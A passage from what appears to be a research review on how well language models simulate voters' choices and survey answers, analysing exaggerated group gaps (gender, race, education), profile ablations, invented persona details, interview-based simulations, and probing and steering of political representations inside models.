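When the groups are equally far from 50% on opposite sides, the two processes give identical results. When both are on the same side, sharpening narrows the gap in this example from 30 points to 23, while the stereotype widens it to 78. The gap in log-odds triples in every case, so anyone who estimated θ from that gap alone would mistake sharpening for a stereotype.

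Researchers can separate sharpening from stereotyping by studying groups whose majorities vote the same way. Black and white Democrats both vote heavily Democratic, so sharpening should push the predicted Democratic share for both towards 100% and narrow the gap between them. A racial stereotype should make the predicted share for white Democrats too low, at least when the comparison is with Black Democrats.

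Sharpening probably doesn't explain all of the models' errors. Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. If every model started from the correct shares, sharpening would push them all in the same direction, so at least some of the models must start from the wrong shares.

### Why a model repeats the same answer

The repetition comes largely from the further training that, as Wagner and Abend argue, rewards the best single answer. This training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original probabilities. In its standard mathematical form, the ideal result is

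new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / b),

where b is the strength of the penalty. For a profile whose voters split 70 to 30, the old odds are 2.33. If the reward is the chance of naming the right candidate, the difference in reward is 0.4. With b = 0.1, the new odds are about 127, and the probability of naming the majority candidate rises from 0.70 to 0.99. Developers don't usually train chat models to guess votes, but a general habit of giving the best single answer would have the same effect.

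Written reasoning can make a model's answers more repetitive. Once a model has written that a voter's conservatism outweighs her doubts about Trump, the final answer is almost settled. The probability of the next word then applies to a voter who reasons that way, not to everyone with her profile. To recover the vote probability for the profile, a researcher would have to generate many lines of reasoning and average the answers, and even this fails if the model reaches the same conclusion every time.

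A low temperature explains little of this. In tests by Qi and colleagues at a temperature of 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the same candidate in all five runs for over 99% of respondents. If the model were equally consistent for every profile, its probability of naming that candidate would have to be about 0.998 in each run. At a temperature of 1, the probability would still be almost 0.99. Bisbee and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased the spread of ChatGPT 3.5's answers, but the answers varied too little even at 1.

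### Can such answers be probabilities?

The share of repeated runs that predict a given vote is usable as a probability only if it is calibrated. Claude's results allow a rough check. For 2020, the model matched 85% of the reported votes, and nearly all of its predictions were unanimous across runs. Read as probabilities, those unanimous predictions imply certainty, but about 15% of them were wrong.

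Changing every unanimous prediction to 85% would fix the average overconfidence and improve the Brier score from about 0.15 to 0.13. But it would assign every voter the same chance of being an exception, because the five answers are identical for almost everyone and so don't show which voters are uncertain.

This check covers only the share of runs, so researchers would need to test separately whether the stated percentages are well calibrated, both overall and within each party and racial group.

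Near-certain answers can also make the total unstable. If many profiles are close to an even split, a slight lean towards one candidate can give that candidate all of their votes. This may be why the direct prompts by Yu and colleagues predicted the votes of ANES respondents so badly. With the profile and year alone, GPT-4o gave Trump 63% of the two-party vote in 2016 and 30% in 2020, while his actual shares among the respondents were 48% and 41%. Adding the parties' policies and the candidates' biographies made the predictions less accurate, at 66% and 10%.

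### When a correct average is enough

Someone who only wants to know who will win may not care whether the model exaggerates the gender gap. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes between measuring what people think and forecasting a countable result, such as the number of ballots for a candidate. A forecaster can use any model that predicts the result well, without interviewing anyone. By that standard, errors for men and women do no harm if they reliably cancel out.

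Tests by Verasight support a narrow version of this argument. In its strongest attempt at synthetic polling, Verasight recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but the results for groups were still inaccurate. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* says that the totals in Verasight's first test were within four points on frequently asked questions, while errors for groups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest ones. Whether a four-point error is acceptable depends on the use, and Futurism reported that Morris considered errors of several points too large for academic, political and most market research. Newer models don't reliably solve the problem. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that using GPT-5 with written reasoning and extra information about voters sometimes reduced accuracy, and that its estimate of immigration attitudes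 was off by 11.3 points.

A predicted total can also be close to the real one because errors cancel out. Yu and colleagues got a slightly closer total for 2016 when they used GPT-4o's guesses of the respondents' ideology instead of the respondents' own answers. They took this as a sign that the model can generate meaningful ideological features. But the guesses can hardly describe the respondents' ideology better than the respondents did, so the closer total more likely reflects cancelled errors.

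Argyle and colleagues also proposed that researchers explore hypotheses on a silicon sample before paying for human respondents. Errors about groups may be tolerable when generating ideas, since the human study can correct them. They matter more when researchers use the silicon sample to design that study. A researcher who trusted ChatGPT's figures on partisan feelings would interview 16 people and expect an 80% chance of detecting the change since 2012. Given the actual spread and change in the ANES data, the chance would be only about 15%.

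Errors in the predictions for each group can also distort a forecast of the total when the mix of voters changes. In the rough figures from the simulation by Yu and colleagues, 74% of men and 20% of women vote Republican, while the real shares are about 51% and 43%. Both pairs of figures give a Republican total of 47% when men and women vote in equal numbers. If women's share of the electorate rose to 53%, the real Republican share would fall by about 0.2 points, but the model's prediction would fall by 1.6 points. A campaign using the model to decide whose turnout to encourage would overestimate the effect of that change almost sevenfold.

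## What happens when the voter's profile is changed

When a model predicts too wide a gender gap, researchers can't tell from the gap alone which part of the profile produced it. Men and women also differ in ideology and education, and the model could exaggerate the effect of either. To find out, researchers can change one item in the profile, keep the rest, and run the model again. The reported votes stay the same, so apart from random variation, any change in the errors comes from changing that item.

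### Six facts about each voter

Qi and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B. They simulated 3,793 voters from the 2012 ANES, 1,978 from 2016 and 5,141 from 2020. Each profile listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, in that order. The prompt asked only for a candidate's name.

For 2020, Claude matched 84.8% of reported votes and Llama 85.8%, and their Democratic totals were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. Most of the errors for men and for less educated voters were much larger. The table gives the predicted Democratic share minus the reported one, in points:

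| Group | Claude 2012, 2016, 2020 | Llama 2012, 2016, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5, −9.4, −10.6 | −12.0, −13.7, −2.7 |
| High school or less | −4.7, −7.6, −10.8 | −11.0, −16.2, −6.3 |

Claude also overstated how Democratic women were, by 3.3, 8.6 and 3.5 points, so its errors for both men and women widened the gender gap. Llama's general lean towards the Republicans explains part of its errors in 2012 and 2016, but Llama also widened the gap in every election.

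Errors by race were less regular. Claude had no statistically significant error for any racial group in 2016. In 2020 its predicted Democratic share was 4.1 points too low for white voters and 13.5 points too high for Native Americans, though only 89 respondents were Native American.

Running each profile five times and taking the majority did not significantly change the largest racial error. Claude's accuracy stayed at 85% because it made the same mistakes about the same people every time. If each run had an independent 15% chance of being wrong about a voter, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

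### Profiles with a single fact

Qi and colleagues measure gap amplification in a way that works for any number of groups. Let s be a group's reported Democratic share, m the share the model predicts, and n the size of the group. Gap amplification is the slope of the line that best predicts m from s, with larger groups counting for more:

gap amplification = Σ n(s − s̄)(m − m̄) / Σ n(s − s̄)²

Here s̄ and m̄ are the averages over all voters. For two groups, the slope is the predicted gap divided by the reported gap. A lean that shifts every group by the same number of points does not change the slope, because it moves m and m̄ equally.

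To see what each label does by itself, the researchers gave the models profiles that contained only a race, a gender or a level of education, and ran each one 20 times. Claude named the same candidate all 20 times for every group. They then compared these results with those for the full profiles:

| Gap amplification, 2020 | Race | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one fact | 3.1 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
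| Llama, one fact | 2.6 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude, full profile | 1.10 | 3.58 | 1.34 |
| Llama, full profile | 1.00 | 2.34 | 1.11 |

The figure of 18.1 for gender is high mostly because the gender gap in the survey was small, not because Claude exaggerates gender far more than race. Giving every woman to Biden and every man to Trump produces a gap of 100 points, the largest possible. That is 18.1 times the gap in the survey, where women were only about 5.5 points more Democratic than men. Race and education divide voters more, so the same all-or-nothing answers produce smaller ratios.

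Qi and colleagues interpret these answers as a fixed stereotype that ties each group to a party. That may be right, but the prompt allowed only a name. Trump led by 2 points among men in the Pew study of the 2020 electorate. A model that knew this exactly, and always named the likelier candidate, would also give every man to Trump. (Llama declined to answer half of the gender-only prompts, including 14 of the 20 about a man, so its 11.8 comes from few answers.)

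The full profiles are a better test, because ideology gives the model another basis for its predictions. With these profiles, amplification falls to about 1 for race in both models but stays well above 1 for gender. The 95% interval for Claude's gender amplification is wide, from 2.55 to 6.36, mainly because the real gap is small and uncertain. But Claude predicted a gap of almost 20 points, which would be about 2.5 times the real gap even if that were 8 points, the previous section's rough estimate for the whole electorate.

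### Can one rate of exaggeration explain all three gaps?

In the representativeness formula, θ measures how strongly a belief exaggerates the difference between groups. If Claude applied the same θ to every label, estimates of θ from the gender, education and race gaps should all be equal.

No single θ comes close to fitting all three labels: gender, education and race. When shares are near 50%, a ratio of gaps in points is close to the ratio in log-odds, so θ is about ½ × (3.58 − 1) = 1.29 for gender and ½ × (1.34 − 1) = 0.17 for education. This approximation is less reliable for race, because gaps in points understate the exaggeration when a group is almost unanimous. The figures from Argyle and colleagues imply that roughly 50% of white and 94% of Black respondents voted for Biden in 2020. With θ = 1.29, the formula turns these into 3% and almost 100%, but Claude's actual errors were about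 4 points for white voters and less than 1 point for Black voters.

A model that always names the likelier candidate could produce this uneven pattern even if its estimates for each group were accurate. Suppose 48% of moderate men and 52% of moderate women vote Democratic. The model would predict a Democratic vote for none of the men and all of the women, so the gap would grow from 4 points to 100, making it 25 times as wide. If 48% of moderate white voters and 93% of moderate Black voters vote Democratic, the gap would grow from 45 points to 100, making it only 2.2 times as wide. Always picking the likelier candidate exaggerates small gaps most, and the gender gap is the smallest of the three.

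Qi and colleagues tested part of the rounding explanation by averaging Llama's five answers for each voter instead of taking the majority. This didn't shrink the predicted gender gap in 2020, which was 2.4 times the real one with averages and 2.3 times with majorities. But Llama gave the same answer in all five runs for 84% to 90% of voters, so for most voters the average was the same as the majority answer. Asking Llama for percentages would test the explanation properly.

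### Removing race, gender or education

The researchers also removed one label at a time from the full profile and compared the errors across the groups that the label defines. All figures are in points, for 2020:

| Model | Label removed | Largest group error | Average group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 |
| Claude | Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 |
| Claude | Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 |
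| Llama | Race | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 |
| Llama | Gender | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Llama | Education | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |

Removing the gender label cut Claude's gender gap from 3.6 to 1.3 times the real one. The remaining gap was about 7 points, so the other five facts alone produced slightly more than the whole real gap. The label added another 12 or 13 points, which the reported votes don't justify. For the label to add that much, gender had to decide Claude's answer for only about one voter in eight.

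However, removing gender made the predicted Democratic total less accurate. The errors for men and women were now 6.2 and 4.6 points. Because the predicted gap between men and women was nearly right, both errors must have been in the same direction, probably towards the Republicans. The Democratic total was therefore off by about 5 points, compared with 3 when the profile included gender. The overuse of gender had offset part of a general lean.

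Removing race from the profile had the opposite effect. Claude's predicted Democratic share for Black voters went from within 1 point of the reported share to 18.5 points below it. The average racial error rose by over 40% in both models, a statistically significant increase. The change in the largest racial error was not significant, partly because that error had been for Native American voters, a small group.

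This is probably because ideological labels mean different things in different groups. Black voters who call themselves moderate or conservative vote Democratic much more often than white voters who describe themselves the same way, and a model that isn't given race has to treat them alike. The race label therefore adds information to this profile, and both models gave it about the right weight on average. Gender adds little beyond the other facts, and both models relied on it too much. Only Claude relied too much on education.

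Changes in accuracy were almost no help in detecting these effects. Removing race from the profile lowered Claude's accuracy by half a point, and removing gender lowered it by 0.4 points, but neither change was significant. Removing education raised Llama's accuracy by about a point, although its group errors hardly changed.

Qi and colleagues warn that the models may have memorised published vote shares for each group, which could explain the good results for Black voters. If they did, they memorised only some of the shares, because both models got the gender gap badly wrong even though news organisations publish the vote by gender as prominently as the vote by race.

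### What if the model also knows the voter's party?

None of these profiles gave the voter's party, which is the most useful fact for predicting a vote. Holtdirk and colleagues measured each item's importance in their German data by shuffling its values among respondents and checking how much less accurate a logistic regression became. Shuffling party identification lowered accuracy by about 31 percentage points, around four times as much as shuffling age, the next most important item.

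The results for race could change a great deal once a profile includes party. When party is missing, race gives Claude some information about it, because a Black conservative is more likely to be a Democrat than a white conservative is. If the profile already lists the voter as a Democrat, race adds much less information and should get less weight. A model that kept the same weight on race would exaggerate racial differences, even though it had reproduced them accurately before. One that reduced the weight correctly would be following survey structure. Qi and colleagues' tests can't distinguish between these models, for either race or gender.

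A direct test would change a voter's race while holding party fixed, then compare the change in the predicted vote with the difference between such voters in a survey. No published study appears to have done this. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) included party and twelve other attributes, such as race, gender and education, in their voter profiles, but they tested how the simulated voters reacted to new information.

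Wali and Tayyab measured changes in attitudes rather than votes. Their sample was 526 registered voters who had taken part in America in One Room, a 2019 event where people read balanced policy briefings and answered the same questions before and after. On questions about the opposing party, real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Simulated participants run on GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. This happened for Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, so a bias against one party can't explain it. Wali and Tayyab attribute it to stereotypes of how partisans react. These results don't show how much of the reaction came from the party label and how much from race or the other attributes.

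One test that included each person's party without changing it offers some indirect evidence about race. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave GPT-4o mini the demographics, ideology and party of 1,500 people surveyed by Verasight. Among the simulated Black respondents, 85% disapproved of Trump's performance as president, compared with 70% of the real ones. If about 180 of the 1,500 people were Black, sampling error would explain at most about 7 of those 15 points.

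This result is consistent with a demographic stereotype, where the model relies too heavily on race even when it has the party label. But the profiles didn't say which party independents lean toward, so the model may have used race to guess their party and based its prediction on that guess. Separate results for Black Democrats, independents and Republicans would help to distinguish these explanations.

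### Telling the model to be fair

Qi and colleagues tried to reduce the model's racial errors by adding an instruction. It told the model to weigh individual factors such as ideology, but also to stop understating the voting preferences of people of the voter's race or ethnicity.

Claude's largest error for any racial group rose from 5.1 to 14.0 points in 2012, from 7.1 to 16.7 in 2016, and from 12.4 to 25.8 in 2020, though the 2016 change could be chance. In 2020 the largest error was again for the 89 Native American respondents. The 2012 increase was for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, whose predicted Democratic share went from 4 to 14 points too high. Gap amplification for race in 2020 rose from 1.10 to 1.27. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points in any year.

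The wording probably explains much of this. It implies that people of one race share a voting preference, and a model can follow it by predicting that more of them will vote for the candidate the model associates with the group. Fair predictions would include the right number of people who vote differently from their group's majority.

A second version put the individual and group considerations in separate blocks and told the model not to let race override the rest of the profile. With Claude, the largest racial errors rose less than with the first version, and the increase was not significant, but the predicted racial gap in 2020 was still 1.22 times the real one. Neither version came close to correcting the predicted gender gap.

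The prompt with separate blocks moved Llama's predictions for every group towards the Democrats, which offset its Republican lean in 2012 and 2016. Its total error therefore fell from 8.3 to 1.9 points in 2012 and from 4.7 to 0.4 in 2016, and its largest errors by gender and education fell too. In 2020, when Llama had almost no lean to offset, neither instruction changed any of the largest errors significantly. The instructions also made the prompt longer and changed its structure, so their content may not explain every effect.

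Instructions about bias can help. The warning that Jeoung and colleagues tried reduced exaggeration in most of their models. That warning described the mistake in general terms, while the instruction here drew attention to race. But the wording may not explain the different results, because the two studies also used different models and questions.

### The same facts in a different order

If a model gave each fact a stable weight, the order of the facts wouldn't matter. Shor and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. Using 200 respondents and 30 policy questions, they shuffled the order of the demographic and ideological facts in the profiles 100 times and kept the wording the same.

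The gap between the highest and lowest support for a policy ranged from 6 points, for more border patrols, to 20 points, for allowing abortion only in cases such as rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. It was at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions.

These ranges overstate the effect of a typical reordering, because they compare the two most extreme results out of 100. The standard deviation was only about 2 points on a typical question. Some of that variation may be random, since a model that samples its answers gives slightly different results even for the same prompt. The draft has no comparison with repeated runs in one fixed order.

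A limit on this ordinary randomness is easy to work out, though. If a share s of 200 simulated people support a policy and their answers vary independently, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed

√(s(1 − s) / 200).

For the abortion question with the 20-point range, s is 0.306 and the limit is 3.3 points, but the actual figure was 4.0. Three other questions also clearly exceed their limits: abortion to save the mother's life, background checks for gun buyers, and more spending on mental health. So order mattered on at least some questions, and randomness could account for the spread on most of the others.

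The test concerns opinions and reports only overall support, so it doesn't show whether the weight on party or on race changed. But it makes experiments that use only one order harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues always put race first and gender second, ahead of ideology. Some of the excess weight on gender could come from its place near the start, and rerunning the experiment with the traits in shuffled order would show how much.

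Material unrelated to politics can also affect answers. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, the hostility towards the other party in GPT-5.1's answers fell by 0.75 points. Real people's hostility had changed by less than a third as much after the actual briefing.

### Details that a model makes up

More detailed profiles might make a model rely less on stereotypes because they leave less for it to infer. Whether they do depends on where the extra details come from.

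Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, began with 1,000 artificial voters in each of nine states. The profiles included race, age, sex and state, but not party or ideology. GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, correctly predicted the winner of that year's presidential election in every state except Nevada.

The vote shares behind those results were far from the real ones. In California, 98.2% of the simulated voters chose Harris and none chose Trump, while the real figures were 58.7% and 38.5%. Across the nine states, the model gave Harris every Black voter, although Li and Yao put her actual share at 83%. It overstated Trump's share of white voters, at 73.5%, and assigned three-quarters of Native Americans to third parties. In Qi and colleagues' study, Claude and Llama made Native Americans too Democratic,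 so the direction of the error for this group varies between models.

Li and Yao then used longer profiles, to which Llama 3.1 70B had added invented details such as income, education and marital status. GPT-4.1 now predicted only five of the nine states correctly, and its predictions became more Democratic in all nine. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found the same drift when Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and predicted the votes. As the model wrote more about each voter, the predicted vote moved further left, until the Democrat won every state. The drift also appeared with other combinations of models and for the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results could have been in the model's training data.

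Invented details shouldn't move the total at all. If B is the short profile and D stands for the added details, then

P(vote | B) = Σ P(vote | B, D) · P(D | B), summed over all possible details D.

If the details were as common among the invented people as among real people with profile B, they would make some voters more Democratic and others more Republican, and the average would not change. The drift therefore means that the invented people are unrepresentative, that the model reacts wrongly to the details, or both. Li and Yao point out that generated profiles tend to lean left and to be unusually positive. The details in a long generated profile make it look specific, but they come from the model's assumptions and add no information about any real voter.

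They also compared GPT-4.1 with a logistic regression on 2,882 respondents to the 2024 ANES, again without party or ideology. GPT-4.1 predicted 61.0% of votes correctly and the regression 64.8%. Predicting Harris for everyone would have been correct for 53.2%. When asked for its reasons, GPT-4.1 ranked race among the three or four most important facts, while race was not in the regression's top four. This is only weak evidence of a racial stereotype, since a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer, and the size of a regression weight depends on the scale used to measure each item.

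### Details from real people

Details that respondents supply themselves can add real information. Verasight, a firm that sells human surveys, has tried several kinds since 2025. It has a commercial interest in finding that synthetic surveys fail, but it publishes its prompts and reports the cases where synthetic surveys succeed.

In the first report, Morris showed the model 50 real respondents' profiles and their answers to the same question before asking about the next person. This made the predictions worse, raising the average error from 4 to 6 points and lowering the correlation between predicted and actual group results from 0.93 to 0.81.

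In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) found no consistent benefit from adding turnout records or opinions on tariffs, or from using a newer model. A different set-up performed best on each of three questions. Adding attitudes helped the model match individuals more often, but it didn't correct the totals and sometimes made them worse. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model put undecided people on the wrong side.

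Adding a person's past vote to the profile doesn't eliminate the errors either. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) gave GPT-5.2 profiles that included each person's 2024 vote. The average error on political questions was still 12.1 points, although it fell below 4 on some questions that divide the parties sharply. This difference is consistent with a partisan stereotype, which would help where party settles the answer and fail elsewhere. Across all topics, the model also gave common answers too rarely and rare ones too often, but that isn't evidence of a partisan stereotype.

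Verasight's most elaborate attempt, in 2026, seems to contradict the idea of a partisan stereotype. The firm built 1,000 artificial people from census records and gave each one a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote and other traits. GPT-5.4 then assigned a probability to every answer. Its errors were larger by party than by race. The simulated Republicans weren't conservative enough and the simulated Democrats weren't liberal enough, so both groups' answers were too close to an even split.

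Verasight's method of creating these people could produce that result even if GPT-5.4 made no mistakes. Separate statistical models predicted each person's party, ideology and past vote from demographics and place of residence. Suppose a demographic group is split evenly between the parties and 95% of each party's supporters vote for their own candidate. If party and past vote are drawn independently, half of the artificial Democrats in this group will have voted for Trump, instead of 5%. A language model that read such profiles correctly would make Democrats look far too moderate. Verasight checked the predicted traits against national totals, but these can match even when traits are wrongly combined within individual profiles.

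The prompt also told GPT-5.4 to start from each person's party and ideology and then consider their past vote and demographics. Reasoning through the profile this way cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, more than any other change did. Adding current news raised the error on most questions because the simulated people all moved towards the same answers.

Interviews give a model much more information about a person than a list of traits does. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each. A model then simulated each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

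The first version of this work, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, became known for the result that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own two weeks later. The Decoder reported that interviews also made accuracy more even across ideologies and ethnic groups. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, and its results are more mixed:

| What the model received | Answers matched | Gap in accuracy between ideological groups |
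|---|---|---|
| Demographics, including ideology and party | 60.4% | 7.9 points |
| Interview | 69.4% | 6.9 points |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 5.2 points |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 5.2 points |

Giving everyone the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so demographics alone added almost nothing here. The same guess scores 75% on the scale used for the well-known 85% result, so that result is only 10 points better than guessing.

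Interviews alone did not significantly narrow the accuracy gap between ideological groups, and they widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. Survey answers did narrow the ideological gap, with or without an interview. Some groups' own answers are less consistent over time, so a gap of about 5 points may be as small as one should expect and, if so, equal accuracy for every group would be the wrong target.

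Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping directly. They compared each simulated answer with the person's real answer and with the model's prediction from age, gender, race, ideology and party alone. When the model had only a short paragraph that people had written about themselves, its answers were closer to the demographic prediction than to the real answers, by 15.6 percentage points. When it had interviews and survey answers, they were closer to the real answers, by 3.6 points. Because the demographic prediction came from the model rather than from survey data, the test shows how far the model tailors its answers to individuals but not whether it predicts the group's answers accurately.

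Morris and colleagues objected that, in the earlier version, interviews gave no significant advantage in predicting personality or behaviour in economic games. In the current results, interviews improve predictions of personality but still not of choices in the games. Most of the gain on the General Social Survey remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, with 67.1% of answers predicted correctly.

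One of their measures, the correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology, bears on partisan stereotypes in particular. Among the real participants, this correlation averaged 0.26 in absolute value. It was 0.57 when the model simulated participants from demographic profiles, and 0.38 when it used their interviews and survey answers. Even with two hours of conversation and a long questionnaire to draw on, the simulated opinions followed ideology about one and a half times as closely as the real ones.

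## Evidence from inside the model and from training on surveys

Changing a profile shows which items affect a model's predictions, but not how the model uses the profile to predict a vote. With open-weight models, researchers can examine the model's internal calculations, alter them as the model runs, or train the model further on real survey answers.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers (activations) and updates the list in a series of steps (layers). Llama 3.1 8B, which Qi and colleagues tested, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each token. The model computes the probabilities for the next word from the last token's numbers after the final layer.

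A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a label from the activations. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + constant.

A researcher fits the weights to examples with known labels, such as texts by Democrats and Republicans, and then tries the probe on new texts. The weights also define a direction in which the score rises fastest. Steering means adding a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model works:

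new activations = old activations + α × direction.

A larger α pushes harder, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. If a voter profile contains the word "Black", for example, a probe should be able to recover the voter's race whether or not the predicted vote depends on it. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but strong steering may produce activations that no real prompt would. Removing a direction comes closer to testing what the model normally uses, although the same information may remain elsewhere in the activations.

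### Ideology as a direction

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a left–right direction in three models with about 7 billion parameters. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations just before the statement began. From these activations, probes predicted each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a left–right position that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. When the researchers averaged the predictions of the 32 best probes, the rank correlation with the actual scores was between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the model. With the scores shuffled, individual probes reached only about 0.15.

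Party alone could produce much of this correlation. Suppose half of the politicians belong to each party and every Democrat stands to the left of every Republican. If the probe always separates the parties, then

rank correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × (rank correlation within each party).

A probe that ordered the members of each party at random would still score 0.75. A score of 0.87 implies a correlation of about 0.48 within the parties, so the activations seem to distinguish moderates from hardliners to some extent. This counts against the idea that the models represent politics only as two camps. But these politicians were well known, and the models were probably trained on text that discussed many of them by name.

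The direction generalized beyond politicians' names. Without retraining, the same probes ranked 400 news outlets from left to right much as human raters had, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Adding the direction to the activations made essays on issues such as abortion more conservative, and subtracting it made them more liberal.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for party rather than ideology inside Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A probe at layer 18 did much better, with an AUC (the chance that it scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one) of 0.945.

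AUC and accuracy can't be compared directly, but the average scores for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed two equally wide bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. The activations therefore contained much more information about party than the model's answers did. Some of the probe's advantage comes from its training on labelled tweets, which the prompt didn't include.

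Removing the party direction did not reliably make the model's text neutral. Llama still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument about government control. Tam suggests that party information may also lie in other directions or reappear in later layers.

Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political direction can also mix several ideas. Tam's direction consisted partly of party talking points, such as voting rights for Democrats and immigration enforcement for Republicans. When Tam pushed the model to the left and asked about the American Dream, the model wrote about the brutal treatment of people of colour. This single answer is weak evidence, but it illustrates the overlap between party and race that could distort vote predictions.

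### Steering by ideology barely moves votes

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) steered three models along an ideology direction like Kim and colleagues' and asked them whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". The liberal personas favoured Biden at every steering strength. When Zhang steered the conservative personas to the right, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B moved slightly and inconsistently towards Trump, but Llama 2 7B moved towards Biden.

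The weak effect on votes is surprising because the same kind of steering strongly affected another task. When Zhang steered Llama 2 to the left, it labelled more political statements as conservative, and when steered to the right, it labelled more as liberal. To explain the difference, Zhang suggests that votes may depend on other information, such as how the model represents the two candidates, or that the word "liberal" may already have moved the activations so far that further steering makes little difference.

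The second explanation could work because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 100%. Steering that lowers the log-odds of a Biden vote by 2 reduces a probability of 50% to 12%, but reduces 99.9% only to 99.3%. Zhang's result is therefore consistent with a partisan stereotype, in which the label determines the vote. Ideology may still play a part in the prediction, since the label could act through the same direction that was steered. Steering could more easily change the predicted vote for profiles of moderates or pure independents.

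### A racial direction that moved votes

A direction based on race, which Qi and colleagues had hoped would reduce racial errors, had a clearer effect. They drew 100 White voters and 100 Black, Hispanic or Asian and Pacific Islander voters from the 2020 ANES and ran their profiles through Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 16, they recorded the activations for the last token of each prompt and calculated the main direction separating the second group from the first. They added this direction, with α = 1, for every voter in the 2020 sample.

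The push changed 367 of about 5,100 votes, 315 towards Biden and 52 towards Trump. It raised the Democratic share in every group, and the error in the total grew from 1.4 to 6.6 points. The largest error by gender rose from 5.2 to 10.1 points, while the largest error by race rose only from 16.9 to 18.2. Individual accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Stronger pushes overwhelmed the profiles. In a trial with 200 voters, the researchers measured the Democratic share at several strengths:

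| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted Democratic share | 58% | 65% | 73% | 99% | 100% |

One explanation is that the model's direction for "not White" overlaps with its direction for "Democrat", so pushing the activations along one also moves them along the other. This predicts the shift towards Biden, but so do other explanations.

The way Qi and colleagues built the direction could have produced the shift by itself. They didn't match the two groups on ideology, education or vote, so the groups differed in more than race. The model also produces its answer at the last token, and Tam found that party information in the same model had largely settled by layer 14, so the activations at layer 16 may already reflect the candidate the model is about to name.

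Suppose being non-White adds a vector r to the activations and a coming Biden answer adds a separate vector b. If the model predicts Biden for 80% of the non-White voters and 50% of the White voters, the difference between the group averages is

(r + 0.8b) − 0.5b = r + 0.3b.

Adding this difference pushes every voter towards Biden, even if r has no effect on the vote. Qi and colleagues' direction was almost parallel to the difference between the group averages, so it has the same problem.

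Llama's predictions might also shift towards Biden whenever something disturbs its activations. Steering with a random direction of the same length would test this. So would reversing the racial direction, which should move votes towards Trump if the direction represents a real axis. Qi and colleagues report neither test. Pure noise is an unlikely explanation, because it should move close votes both ways. Their prompt with separate blocks for individual and group considerations had that effect, moving 175 votes towards Biden and 163 towards Trump.

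Even if race does affect the predictions, that wouldn't prove that the model stereotypes voters, because these profiles omit party. A model that follows the patterns in survey data should also become more likely to predict Biden when a White voter's activations move towards those of non-White voters. To judge whether Llama's response is too strong, researchers would need to know how much of the distance between the groups a push of α = 1 covers.

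The experiment therefore shows that a small change inside the model can shift predicted votes across the whole electorate, but it provides little evidence about race in particular. A more informative version would match the two groups on ideology, education and predicted vote, and include party in the profiles. Qi and colleagues also suggest calculating a separate direction for each racial group and applying it only to that group's members.

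### Party signals in German profiles

In *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025) studied how voter profiles activate representations of six German parties in 14 language models. They trained probes on the parties' own positions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that helps Germans compare parties before an election, and found the internal components of each model that best matched each party's probe. They then measured how strongly profiles with details such as age, education, region and left–right position activated these components, and converted the results into a share for each party.

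To compare these shares with a survey of the 2021 election, they used normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(6).

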